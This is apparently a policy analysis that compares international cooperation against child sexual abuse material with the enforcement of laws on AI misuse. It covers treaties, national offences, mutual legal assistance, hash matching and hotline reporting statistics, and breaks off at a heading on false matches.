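# Cross-border policing of child exploitation as a model for enforcing rules on AI misuse

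## What is being compared, and how an enforcement case crosses borders

Police forces in many countries have worked together for decades against people who make, share and keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other records of the sexual abuse or sexual depiction of a child. They pool databases of known images, run joint operations against websites, and send one another evidence under treaties. Legislators are now writing rules against harmful uses of artificial intelligence, and the people who break those rules may live abroad or run a model privately on their own computers. Police investigating child exploitation have already faced both problems, so their record gives some evidence of what a state can enforce in these cases. How well that evidence applies to AI depends a good deal on the rule in question.

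The term CSAM has largely replaced "child pornography", though older treaties and many national laws keep the old phrase. ECPAT, an international network of child-protection groups, explains in its *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025) that the material is itself a form of abuse, which the word "pornography" hides. AI-generated CSAM here means CSAM made or altered with an AI model, whether or not a real child is recognisable in it. Parti and Szabó (2024), in *The Legal Challenges of Realistic and AI-Driven Child Sexual Abuse Material*, use "AI-generated" only for pictures of fictional children and call altered pictures of real children "AI-manipulated". The distinction matters in some courts, but investigators often cannot apply it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that partial edits with AI can make it hard to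 tell whether a picture shows ongoing abuse, a victim police have already found, or a fabrication.

### One case, four countries

In a hypothetical case, a man in Japan copies photographs of a 14-year-old girl in Portugal from her social media account. He uses an AI image service to turn them into sexual images, then threatens to publish them unless she pays. An American company runs the service and stores its customers' files on servers in the United Kingdom.

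Witting (2020), in *Child sexual abuse in the digital era*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden, built her analysis on a similar fiction, with a Dutch child, a crime in Canada, an American server and a downloader in South Africa. Her phrase for such offences is "transnational by default". The reporting figures fit it: of the reports that the main American hotline received in 2023, 91.7% involved uploads by users outside the United States, according to Parti and Szabó. (That share partly reflects where the big platforms have their headquarters.)

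The Portuguese police need five things: a shared offence, detection, identification of the offender, usable evidence, and action.

A *shared offence* comes first because foreign authorities may refuse to help with something their own law permits. Lawyers call the requirement that an act be a crime in both states dual criminality. The UK government's guidance for foreign authorities, *Request for mutual legal assistance in criminal matters* (2022), generally requires it only for coercive measures such as searches. British officials compare the underlying conduct, whatever the offence is called. Making the images in this case is already a crime in the UK, so a Portuguese request should meet this requirement. Cases involving images of children who do not exist could be harder to pursue in other countries, because one of the main treaties lets its members exempt some of that material.

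*Detection* may start with the girl telling someone. Otherwise it falls to the company. The standard technique, hash matching, finds copies of known images by comparing short digital fingerprints, so it misses a newly generated image, which has no fingerprint on file. British border officers can scan a phone against the national database of known material in about 15 seconds, but that scan misses new material too. An AI company can also screen what its customers type and what the model returns, and American law requires it to report the CSAM it finds.

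*Identification* means finding the person behind an account name. The company may have an internet address or a payment card on record, and police can ask for these directly, though the company may choose whether to answer. Someone in Japan then has to connect the address to a household, and the household to the man.

*Usable evidence* is whatever a court will accept as proof against him. *Action* is the final step, in which Japanese police arrest him, a court extradites him, or the company closes his account and deletes the files. The order is not strict. A host can take images down without anyone learning who made them, which helps the girl but leaves the man free to move to another service, a move criminologists call displacement. The host is an intermediary, a company on which offenders depend. When police can't reach the offender, they may only be able to act against an intermediary.

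Witting finds that many countries can have the right to prosecute such a case. States can base jurisdiction on where the act took place, where the computer was, or the nationality of the offender or the victim, so in her fictional case every country where someone opened the file could claim it. But a state normally can't investigate in another country without that country's consent. As Witting puts it, "Universal jurisdiction does not mean universal investigation". Portugal may have the right to try the man but be unable to open files on a server in England.

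### Knowing who did it and proving it

Police can seek help from another country informally, by asking its police directly, or through a formal request. The informal route takes days rather than months, according to *Informal international cooperation mechanisms*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. But Japan answers informal requests only if the other country does not intend to use the answer as evidence, and the United States expects a formal request to follow. A detective in Lisbon could therefore learn a suspect's name from Tokyo within a week but have no evidence to present in court.

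The slow way is mutual legal assistance (MLA), the formal process by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for a criminal case. Under the British guidance, a foreign force can get a voluntary statement or an interview through the police channel, but it needs MLA for a search, testimony on oath, or a production order, which is a binding order to a company to hand over data. To get any of these, the Portuguese must send a letter of request, in English or with a translation, that sets out the facts, quotes the law the man has broken and shows a clear link between the files and the offence. They should not enclose any indecent images. British officers must obtain a search warrant from a British court, even if the Portuguese already have one of their own. If they seize a computer, they normally examine it themselves and pass on only what the warrant covered. EU states use a faster instrument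 among themselves, the European Investigation Order, but the UK stopped accepting it when it left the EU.

The same guidance recommends using the police channel first, because a request based on good intelligence is less likely to be returned for lack of detail. In many legal systems, material gathered by British police can also be used directly as evidence if those police give permission. Whether material counts as intelligence or evidence depends mostly on the law of the country that will hold the trial, and on whether officers can document who handled a file at each stage.

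Several bodies help with such requests. INTERPOL relays messages and notices among the police of more than 190 countries but cannot arrest anyone. Europol, the European Union's police agency, helps member states share information and coordinate operations. Eurojust does similar work for the Union's prosecutors and judges. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit organisation, runs the CyberTipline, the hotline to which American companies report. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assesses reports of abusive material and gets it removed from the internet. Both organisations are unusual in being legally allowed to hold CSAM, which AI companies may not do, with narrow exceptions.

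### The same case without a company in the middle

So far, the model has been a hosted one, which users reach only through its provider's servers, so the American company could log the man's requests, refuse them, and report him. Suppose he had instead used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter on a private machine.

His act is the same crime, and Japanese police can still arrest him. But no company sees what he types or holds records that a court could order it to hand over, and the server in England is no longer involved. The first trace may be the message to the girl. If he never sends one and keeps the pictures to himself, police will probably find them only if they examine his computer for some other reason. Cases like this are not unusual. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abusive material now comes from models whose parameters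 are public.

### Three kinds of rule

An AI misuse rule can bind the user, the maker or seller of a tool, or the provider of a general model. The three cases differ in who the offender is, what counts as proof and what the penalty is, but writers on AI policy often discuss enforcement as though they were one problem.

User rules punish a person for doing harm with AI, and many of them are not new. British law has long covered images that merely look like photographs, however they are made. If the man in Japan had been in Britain, he would have broken the law even without any legislation on AI.

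Tool rules punish people who make or supply things built for abuse. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", which can be a program, a file or an online service, with up to five years in prison. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that offenders were tuning ordinary models on abuse imagery and selling the results, and that although the images were illegal, the tuned models were not. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and an internet company that unknowingly stores such a model is not liable if it removes it promptly on finding out. The offence extends to acts abroad by British nationals and companies, but not by foreign sellers. In July 2026 the official text still marked the section as not yet in force. Until it takes effect,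 a foreign force's request for British police to seize a tuned model, with no images to go with it, may well fail the dual criminality test.

Provider rules require companies to build in safeguards. The clearest example is the European Union's new ban on AI systems that generate CSAM or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026. The ban combines all three kinds of rule. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news summary of the political deal, it covers systems sold for the purpose, systems sold without reasonable safety measures, and people who use a system to make such content. The second category is the novel one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the test as whether such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" where effective safeguards are missing, which can cover a general-purpose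 model whose maker never intended any abuse. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines run to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites, which make clothed people appear naked, were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but it does show that a ban does not take a website offline by itself.

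Child-exploitation policing resembles user rules most closely. The treaties behind it punish people for producing, distributing, possessing or viewing material. ECPAT notes that a proposed EU directive would extend the definition of CSAM to instructions for committing abuse, making it the first binding international text aimed at material that enables abuse. Police methods also focus on users. Officers match a file, trace an account, seize a disk and arrest its owner, which requires a person and a forbidden file. AI-generated CSAM is also a forbidden file, so the same methods can be used against its makers, although detection works somewhat less well. The methods apply in part to tool rules, since a tuned model is also a file, and some hosting platforms already block uploads of known ones by fingerprint.

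The comparison is weak for provider rules. A provider breaks these rules by leaving a safeguard out of a lawful product, and proving that requires testing the product. Kale and colleagues describe how difficult this is in the United States, where deliberately generating CSAM is a crime even for a tester. Developers and hotlines may not do it, and the police may but often lack the money or expertise. The penalty is also a regulator's fine, and MLA exists for criminal cases, so a regulator pursuing a company abroad cannot count on MLA. American companies' long-standing duty to report CSAM is a kind of provider rule, but reporting what they have found is much less demanding than designing a model that will not produce the material.

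### What the evidence can show

The evidence comes in several kinds, each with limits. Legal texts show what states have promised to punish, but not whether they do. Reporting data count what companies and hotlines found, so they rise both when offending increases and when analysts search more. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies a count of 13 the year before. The increase is real, but the percentage is so large mostly because the earlier count was tiny.

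Surveys of police and prosecutors are the best source on delay, though busy or disappointed people may answer differently from everyone else. Case reports prove that an operation can work, but agencies publicise the ones that did. The first AI cases are too few to calculate a success rate. Technical studies establish what someone could do with a downloaded model, but they don't measure how many people do it. Only measurement studies give direct evidence of whether enforcement reduces the harm. They compare offending before and after an intervention, and preferably also against something the intervention did not affect.

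Arrest counts don't show how many people are offending or how likely each offender is to be caught. Suppose police arrest 1,000 of 50,000 offenders in one year and 2,000 of 100,000 in the next. Arrests have doubled, but so has the number of offenders, and each one's risk of arrest is still 2%. Nobody knows the real number of offenders. The British factsheet cites an estimate of up to 840,000 people in the UK with a sexual interest in children, most of them unidentified, but the share who have committed an offence is unknown. Arrests also depend on how hard police look. In a trial at the British border, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded intelligence they could act on. If officers examined ten times as many next year, arrests would very likely rise, even if offending had stayed level or fallen.

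## Legal texts: what states have agreed to punish

Most states have promised by treaty to punish people who make and sell sexual images of real children. They have promised less about images of children who do not exist, and none of the main treaties obliges them to ban AI models built to produce abuse images. Because of dual criminality, these gaps can block a foreign request for help at the outset.

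### Three older treaties

The United Nations adopted the Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 2000. States that join it must criminalise producing, distributing, importing, exporting, offering and selling CSAM.

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is more detailed. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drew it up as a general treaty on cybercrime and opened it to states worldwide. Article 9, as printed in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2023), covers producing child sexual abuse material for distribution by computer, offering it, distributing it, procuring it and possessing it. The article applies to pictures of a minor or of a person who appears to be a minor, and to "realistic images representing a minor". The last group includes convincing AI-generated pictures of children who do not exist. Cartoons fall outside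 it, so the convention leaves them to each state.

States may also opt out of parts of Article 9 by making a reservation. They can drop the clauses on realistic images and on people who merely look like minors, as well as the offences of procuring and possessing. The United States applies those two clauses only as far as its constitution allows, according to the text of its reservation kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Andorra and Argentina opted out of both clauses altogether, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* records. Argentina added that dual criminality is fundamental to its law on cooperation, so a foreign request about a wholly synthetic image could well fail there. These reservations date from 2016 and 2018, though, and a country can tighten its own law without withdrawing one, so they may not reflect what each country punishes today.

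The third treaty, the Lanzarote Convention of 2007, deals only with the sexual exploitation and abuse of children, and its Article 20 has a similar opt-out. By June 2026, 82 countries had joined the Budapest Convention and 48 had joined the Lanzarote Convention, according to the Council of Europe leaflet *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (2026).

That month the committees that oversee the two conventions met together for the first time. The Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026) records their conclusion that both treaties apply whatever technology the offender used, and cover fully synthetic pictures as well as altered pictures of real children. Police can therefore use the treaties' investigative powers in AI cases, including those in a newer protocol on electronic evidence. A defendant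 will now find it harder to argue that treaties from 2001 and 2007 were never meant to cover generative AI. The committees could not cancel states' reservations, but they encouraged states to review them, given how realistic and numerous the images have become.

### The UN convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could lead countries outside the Budapest Convention to adopt similar offences. China, Russia and Viet Nam have signed it.

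Three articles in the Council of the European Union's official copy of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) concern sexual images and abuse. Article 14 covers much the same acts involving child sexual abuse material as the Budapest Convention, and adds accessing and financing it. Article 15 covers grooming, and Article 16 covers sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. Article 16 may do little about AI-generated images, because it defines an intimate image as a recording that was private when it was made, and a fabricated nude picture was never a private recording.

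Article 14 also leaves a gap for synthetic material, because a state may limit the offence to material that represents "an existing person". Japan insisted on a distinction of this kind during the negotiations, on the ground that unreal material does not directly infringe a real person's rights, according to Digital Watch, a service that reports on digital diplomacy. The distinction would not help the man in Japan who altered photographs of a Portuguese girl, because the girl exists. *The New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography*, from the conservative American group C-Fam, argues that the Optional Protocol already requires states to punish virtual material and that the new treaty undercuts it. Article 14 partly addresses this objection by preserving any international obligation that protects children better. A state already bound to punish synthetic images would therefore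 stay bound, but a state that had not accepted such a duty could still leave them out.

The convention is a long way from taking effect. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed it by 4 December 2026 and three had ratified it. The United States has not signed. Governments are still signing at a fair pace, since the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories in July, but none has ratified since Azerbaijan and Viet Nam did in April.

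Qatar ratified first, in February, and declared that it was not bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16. Its reservation, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, cites conflicts with Islamic law, national legislation and the country's values. Qatar may object to the exemptions, one of which lets states leave teenagers' consensual images unpunished, rather than to punishing abuse material. Even so, one of the first three parties has rejected all three articles relevant here. Russia, which proposed the treaty, also plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*.

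### Models built for abuse

Both cybercrime conventions contain an offence for criminal tools, but it covers only programs designed mainly for hacking or for interfering with data and computers. It does not cover a model tuned on abuse pictures. Prosecutors could instead use the rules on accomplices, since both conventions require states to punish people who help commit the listed crimes. They would have to prove that a buyer used the model to make illegal images and that the seller meant to help. An offence aimed at the tool itself would let them prosecute the seller without finding that buyer.

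The UN convention may still help in such cases. It provides for sharing electronic evidence about any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The new British offence on abuse-image generators carries up to five years. Once the convention and the offence are both in force, British police could use the convention to seek evidence about a tuned model, although it does not require states to ban such models. The same would apply to any other AI misuse offence with a long enough maximum sentence. The country receiving the request could refuse if its own law permits the conduct.

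### Four legal systems

England and Wales have gone further than most. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares their law with that of the United States. (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of adults.) A 1978 act covers images that look like photographs, a 2009 act covers cartoons and other unrealistic images above a certain threshold, and a 2015 act covers manuals for producing abuse material. The new generator offence depends on what someone made the program for, so a general model's ability to produce CSAM is not enough.

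The same 2026 act creates a defence for testing that has no equivalent in American law. Section 111 lets the government authorise organisations to check whether an AI system will produce CSAM, which would otherwise be a crime. As of November 2026 officials were still working out how to run the scheme, so nobody could yet rely on the defence.

The United States is more permissive because of its constitution. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which targets obscene depictions. To decide whether an image is obscene, a court asks whether an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious artistic,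 literary, political or scientific value. Software cannot determine these things from the file alone. Federal law also covers possession of images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child, which is hard to reconcile with the 2002 ruling if the child is invented.

Federal law has no offence for abuse-specific models, but some state laws do. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, so a seller could try to escape liability by pointing to any other use. Tennessee prohibits tools designed for that purpose. In Minnesota, whoever controls a website or program may not let users "nudify" an identifiable person, whatever the service was meant for. The Minnesota law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which might exclude many privately run models.

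The European Union's directive on child sexual abuse dates from 2011, and the European Commission proposed a replacement in 2024. The existing text covers realistic images, but member states may choose not to punish someone for producing and keeping one for private use if there is no risk of dissemination and no pornographic material showing a real child was used to make it. The drafters were probably thinking of computer graphics. With an AI model, the second condition could depend on what was in the training data, which the user may not know. The 2011 rules apply until the Union adopts the replacement and member states write it into national law. The AI Act's new ban covers AI models built specifically to produce abuse material, but regulators enforce it through fines.

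Ordinary German criminal law might cover people responsible for an AI model, even without a special offence for models. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed a fictional case and then resolved their differences. In the case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and makes realistic abuse images on his own machine. He is the main offender, but the person responsible for the model can be an accomplice if they foresaw the abuse and accepted the risk. The accomplice must be an individual, such as a researcher or a company's legal representative, because German criminal law does not apply to companies.

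Most of the analysis concerns how a prosecutor would prove that state of mind. Missing or outdated safeguards count against the provider. For a downloadable model, the relevant safeguards are those in place when the user downloaded it, since the provider has no control afterwards. If somebody else has retuned the model, that person bears most of the liability. A clause in the terms of use that forbids CSAM gives no protection, and a prosecutor might present it as proof that the provider saw the danger. This last argument seems the weakest, because any sensible provider forbids abuse, and it would be odd if doing so made a conviction easier.

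The study also finds that German courts could try a foreign provider for acts committed entirely outside Germany, because German law allows universal jurisdiction over this crime. German police would still need help from abroad. The whole analysis is four experts' interpretation of statutes, and no court has yet confirmed it.

| | England and Wales | US federal law | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic image of a child who does not exist | Crime | Crime if obscene; otherwise doubtful | Crime |
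| Cartoon kept for private use | Crime above a threshold | Crime if obscene | Lawful |
| Model built to produce abuse images | Crime once the 2026 offence takes effect | No specific offence, though some states have one | Supplier may be an accomplice to the user's crime |

### Legal terms without a technical test

Even where a law covers a type of AI model, someone has to show that a particular model fits the definition. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, searched the statutes for wording that no technical method can yet test conclusively.

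The hardest term to apply is probably "intended". Suppose police seize a laptop with an image model on it, but find no prompts and no pictures. The model can produce abuse images, but perhaps so can many lawful ones. An advertisement, a file name or the forum where the owner obtained it might show what it was for. Without such clues, investigators would have to argue from how specialised the model is. They might measure how readily it produces abuse images compared with other content, or how much it adds to the ordinary model it was built on. No one has established how much specialisation would prove intent, and running the model to test it can itself be a crime. An offender may also have built the capability from several general-purpose parts, none of which is an abuse generator by itself.

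The term "identifiable" is also vague. American law depends heavily on whether a synthetic picture shows a real child, but existing guidance does not settle how closely the picture must resemble the child. Mai and colleagues cite a study of six systems that generate faces, in which software matched the generated faces to real people in the training data. Human reviewers found that some matches were false, including some with no visible face.

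Guidance in both countries treats data that can be converted into an image as if it were the image, so that people can't avoid a possession charge by compressing a file. Existing possession laws would therefore cover a tuned model if it counted as convertible data. The evidence so far weakens the case for counting it. One experiment tried to recover 350,000 of the most-duplicated training pictures from an image model and got near copies of only 109, or about 0.03%. Small models tuned on a few pictures may memorise more of them, but researchers have hardly studied this.

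These gaps will matter less in trials where the circumstances show intent. Courts routinely infer intent from circumstances, and a seller's advertisement of a model for making abuse images is strong evidence of it. Intent is harder to judge for a hosting site that must screen thousands of uploads, or for police who have a file but no record of its history.

### One file, two countries

A man in Leeds uses AI to make cartoon images of an invented child and stores them with a hosting company in Germany. He shows them to nobody. The images are explicit enough to be "prohibited" under British law, so possessing them is a crime in England. British police ask Germany to search the company's server.

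As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read German law, the man has committed no crime, because the images are not realistic and he did not plan to distribute them. The Budapest Convention's clause does not cover the images either, because it applies only to realistic ones. Germany may therefore refuse the search.

If British police then find a message in which he offers to post the pictures on a public forum, his plan to disseminate them could make the conduct criminal in Germany too. A new request that includes the message would have a much better chance of success. One photorealistic image in the folder would have the same effect.

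A tuned model raises the same problem between other countries. If an American sold one to the man in Leeds, British police would find no matching federal offence in the United States, though they might find one in Texas or Tennessee. They could instead ask for help investigating possession of real abuse images, which is a crime in both countries, on the basis that the seller must have had such images to train the model. But they would need evidence of that, and according to Mai and colleagues, no method can yet reliably determine whether a model was trained on real abuse images.

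### The dispute over the UN convention

Dual criminality can obstruct a good case, but it also protects people from foreign laws that their own country rejects. Many opponents of the UN convention fear that it will help governments pursue their critics. The convention defines a serious crime only by the length of the sentence it carries. A state that punishes insulting the president with five years in prison could therefore ask another state for a journalist's messages under the same provisions it would use against a child abuser.

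Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the treaty will affect privacy, free expression and due process, but that governments still cannot agree on what role independent groups should have in monitoring it. Talks on that question failed in January 2026.

Defenders reply that the treaty has protections and that poorer countries need it. UNODC, the UN office that serves as the treaty's secretariat, says it includes human rights safeguards. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the signing that the treaty would leave no country defenceless (Mishra, 2025, *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime*). Article 6 rules out reading the convention as permission to suppress human rights. States need not hand over personal data if their own privacy law forbids it, and they need not assist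 when they have substantial grounds to believe the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

These clauses should protect a journalist whose data is in a country with careful courts. They give much less protection when both governments are repressive, because Article 24 leaves the details of judicial review and other limits to each state's domestic law, and the clause on political requests lets a state refuse but doesn't require it to.

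Governments are discussing a protocol that would add more crimes, and some of the proposals cover AI. China has proposed an offence of intentionally spreading false information with AI, according to Anjum and Abdalla, along with possible liability for advertising, payment and technical services that should have known criminals were using them. Russia's draft covers criminal uses of AI and a long list of other conduct, including "extremism". The EU, the UK, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. The UK wants proof that the convention is insufficient and that other treaties leave a real gap before a new offence is added.

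States agree on the core of the CSAM offence and argue about cases such as cartoons and invented children, but they disagree about whether spreading false information should be a crime at all. If China got the offence it wants, many democracies would probably opt out or refuse requests under it, and a person spreading false information from one of them would remain out of reach of the countries enforcing it.

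The legal texts don't show how often states apply these laws, and a state can ratify all four treaties without ever charging anybody. There are almost no known prosecutions under the newest laws. As of November 2026, Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecution for an abuse-image generator in England and Wales or the United States.

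## Reporting data: how shared databases find offenders and victims

Police in most EU countries get most or all of their reports of online child sexual abuse from the CyberTipline, NCMEC's American hotline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The hotline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from technology companies (NCMEC, *2025 CyberTipline Report*). AI companies already report to it, so its record gives some direct evidence of how detection works when someone misuses an AI model.

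### From a company's server to a local police force

Suppose a man in Gothenburg uses an American chat service to send a friend an abuse image that has circulated for years. The company's software computes a fingerprint of the picture and matches it to one on a list of known material. At some companies, an employee then checks the match. The company sends the CyberTipline the file, the man's account details and the IP address he used.

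NCMEC uses the address to work out that he is probably in Sweden and passes the report to the Swedish police. If a report suggests that a child is in immediate danger, staff move it to the front of the queue, as they did more than 53,000 times in 2025. Swedish officers then decide whether the picture breaks Swedish law. If it does, they still need the man's name, so they must ask an internet provider, and perhaps the American company, for account records.

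American law requires companies to report the CSAM they find but not to search for it. One reason is constitutional, since courts might treat a company that searched on government orders as an arm of the state and demand a warrant. The volume of reports therefore depends heavily on the choices of a few firms. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but only about 300 sent a report in 2025, and five of them sent over 75% of the total.

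The figures also change when the law does. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to online enticement, meaning attempts to lure a child into sexual acts, and to child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC says the trafficking figures now more realistically reflect a crime that companies used to leave out of their reports.

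Because American companies have customers worldwide, 77% of reports in 2025 involved users abroad and 9% involved users in the United States. NCMEC could not determine the location for the other 14%. NCMEC has links with police in 170 countries and territories, and INTERPOL forwards reports to some countries where NCMEC has none. Europol does similar work in Europe, where it processed 1.1 million CyberTipline reports for 24 countries in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

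An American company can report a Swedish user to an American charity, and the charity can tell the Swedish police, without either government making a treaty request. That formal process comes later, when the Swedish police want more evidence from the company.

### Matching known files

Companies use several kinds of fingerprint, or hash. An MD5 hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all, so it finds only exact copies. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which companies have used for over 15 years, summarises what a picture looks like, so it can also match resized or compressed copies. The EU's legislation treats a hash as impossible to turn back into the original picture. A company can therefore keep a list of hashes without keeping any abuse images.

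NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. At the end of 2025, the list held 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

Hash matching also spares analysts from looking at the same pictures repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which fewer than half were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years. Software can recognise repeated files so that staff can examine those nobody has seen before, which are more likely to show a child whose abuse is continuing.

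### Finding the child

A match can lead police to a person who has a picture, but it does not identify the child. INTERPOL's *Innovation* describes child exploitation as one of the rare crimes in which officers start with the evidence and work back to the crime scene. They look for clues to the place and date, such as a wall socket, a school uniform or a voice in the background.

INTERPOL's International Child Sexual Exploitation database lets specialists in different countries compare what they have found. If police in Canada have already identified a child, an officer in Italy who uploads another picture from the same series does not have to identify the child again. The database holds over six million images and videos. INTERPOL (2026) reported that it had helped police identify 65,181 victims and 26,840 offenders between its launch in 2011 and 31 July 2026. Nearly 5,800 of those victims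 were identified in the first seven months of 2026. The identifications cover 75 countries, and according to an earlier INTERPOL page, 72 of INTERPOL's 196 member countries had access.

These are the best available figures on what shared databases achieve for children, but they leave some doubt about how much the databases contributed, because "helped identify" can include cases that local police would have solved anyway, perhaps more slowly. The database also can't show how many children in its six million files remain unidentified.

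Europol brings in specialists from different countries to work on series of abuse images whose victims have not been identified. It also publishes harmless objects cropped from abuse images, such as a shopping bag or a piece of furniture, so that the public can say where the objects come from.

Hotlines work mainly to get abusive material removed. Someone who finds an abusive page reports it to a national hotline, whose analysts assess it and contact the host or pass the report to a hotline in the host's country. INHOPE, the network that connects these hotlines, has 57 members by Amazon's count and 50 by NCMEC's. They processed nearly 4.8 million reports in 2025, 450% more than the year before, according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge*. Offending is unlikely to have grown that much in a year, so some of the increase probably comes from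 changes in how hotlines search and count.

Human assessment makes hotline reports fairly reliable. Hotlines sent Amazon 676 notices about its services in 2025, and Amazon confirmed CSAM in 595 cases (88%). NCMEC also issued more than 172,000 notices of its own that year, and companies took 2.6 days on average to remove the material.

### What the totals measure

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. According to Fight the New Drug, an American anti-pornography group, NCMEC warns that the fall does not mean less abuse. One cause was a new bundling feature that lets companies combine reports about the same viral content. Another was end-to-end encryption, which prevents messaging companies from reading what their users send. Chat, messaging and email services produced 68% of reports concerning the EU in 2022 but 36% in 2024, and the European Commission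 thinks this explains a large part of the drop.

The total fell slightly in 2025, to about 20.3 million, excluding about 1.1 million mistaken reports from Amazon. Including them, it rose to 21.3 million.

The same reports distorted the count for generative AI much more. NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-linked reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, then announced 1.5 million for 2025. Anyone who read these figures as a measure of AI-generated CSAM would have concluded that it had grown more than twentyfold in a year.

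Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume of Amazon's reports "really an outlier" in *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. A researcher writing for Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, had already wondered what was going on at Amazon when the half-year figures appeared. The researcher later learned from Bloomberg that Amazon had been scanning training data, and that the reports concerned suspected copies of known images of real children, not pictures generated by users.

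In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) explained that it had scanned public web data before using it to train models, and had reported 1,098,047 items as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its staff later reviewed them and found that 4,376 were CSAM. Amazon withdrew the other 99.6% as false positives.

The reports would have been of limited use to police even if they had been correct. Amazon had found the files on the public web, so there was no customer to report, and it did not initially say where the files were. It later gave NCMEC the addresses it had for the confirmed files, which could help get them removed.

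NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now puts the 2025 count at more than 400,000 and divides it by what happened:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| A user uploading a file and typing prompts to try to generate it | 30,000+ |
| A user engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without typed prompts | 145,000+ |
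| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but unclear what | 200,000+ |

Training data makes up about 3% of the new count, compared with nearly three-quarters of the old one. About 182,000 reports concern someone who had, made or tried to make such material, and these are the most likely to lead police to an offender. Half the total remains unexplained. The old figure is still in use, including in HEJNU.

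Companies are poor at recording when AI is involved. They have been able to mark a file as AI-generated on the reporting form since October 2023. By the end of 2025 they had marked about 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's own staff had identified more than 158,000.

### Reports that police cannot use

More than 10% of the reports companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC names twelve companies that had this problem in over half their reports. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC says that Amazon and X.AI improved considerably in early 2026, so inexperience may have been part of the problem.

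A complete report can still wait years for attention. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to clear reports they had not prioritised, some dating from 2018. The man in Gothenburg might have had five more years to offend. Sweden also told the Commission that several reports can concern the same user, and that some describe conduct Swedish law permits.

Denmark's figures are the most informative in the Commission's report, because they show what happened as the volume grew:

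| Denmark | Reports received | Cases opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,556 | 2,474 |
| 2023 | 9,938 | 2,278 |
| 2024 | 10,918 | 2,097 |

Reports rose by 44% over the two years, but cases fell by 15%. The extra reports did not lead to more investigations, possibly because they were duplicates or contained too little detail to use, or because the police had no more officers to work on them.

Austria recorded 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children from them. This very low number understates the value of the reports. The children in widely shared pictures often live elsewhere, or police have already found them, and a report can lead to an offender without identifying any child. Germany counted 19,344 identified children that year, but its figure covers all child abuse investigations, including some with no connection to the internet.

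Some national statistics are too poor to use. NCMEC sent 108,800 reports about Poland in 2023, and Poland recorded receiving 117. The European Commission concludes that it can't give a reliable overview of reports, identified children or convictions across the EU.

### False matches

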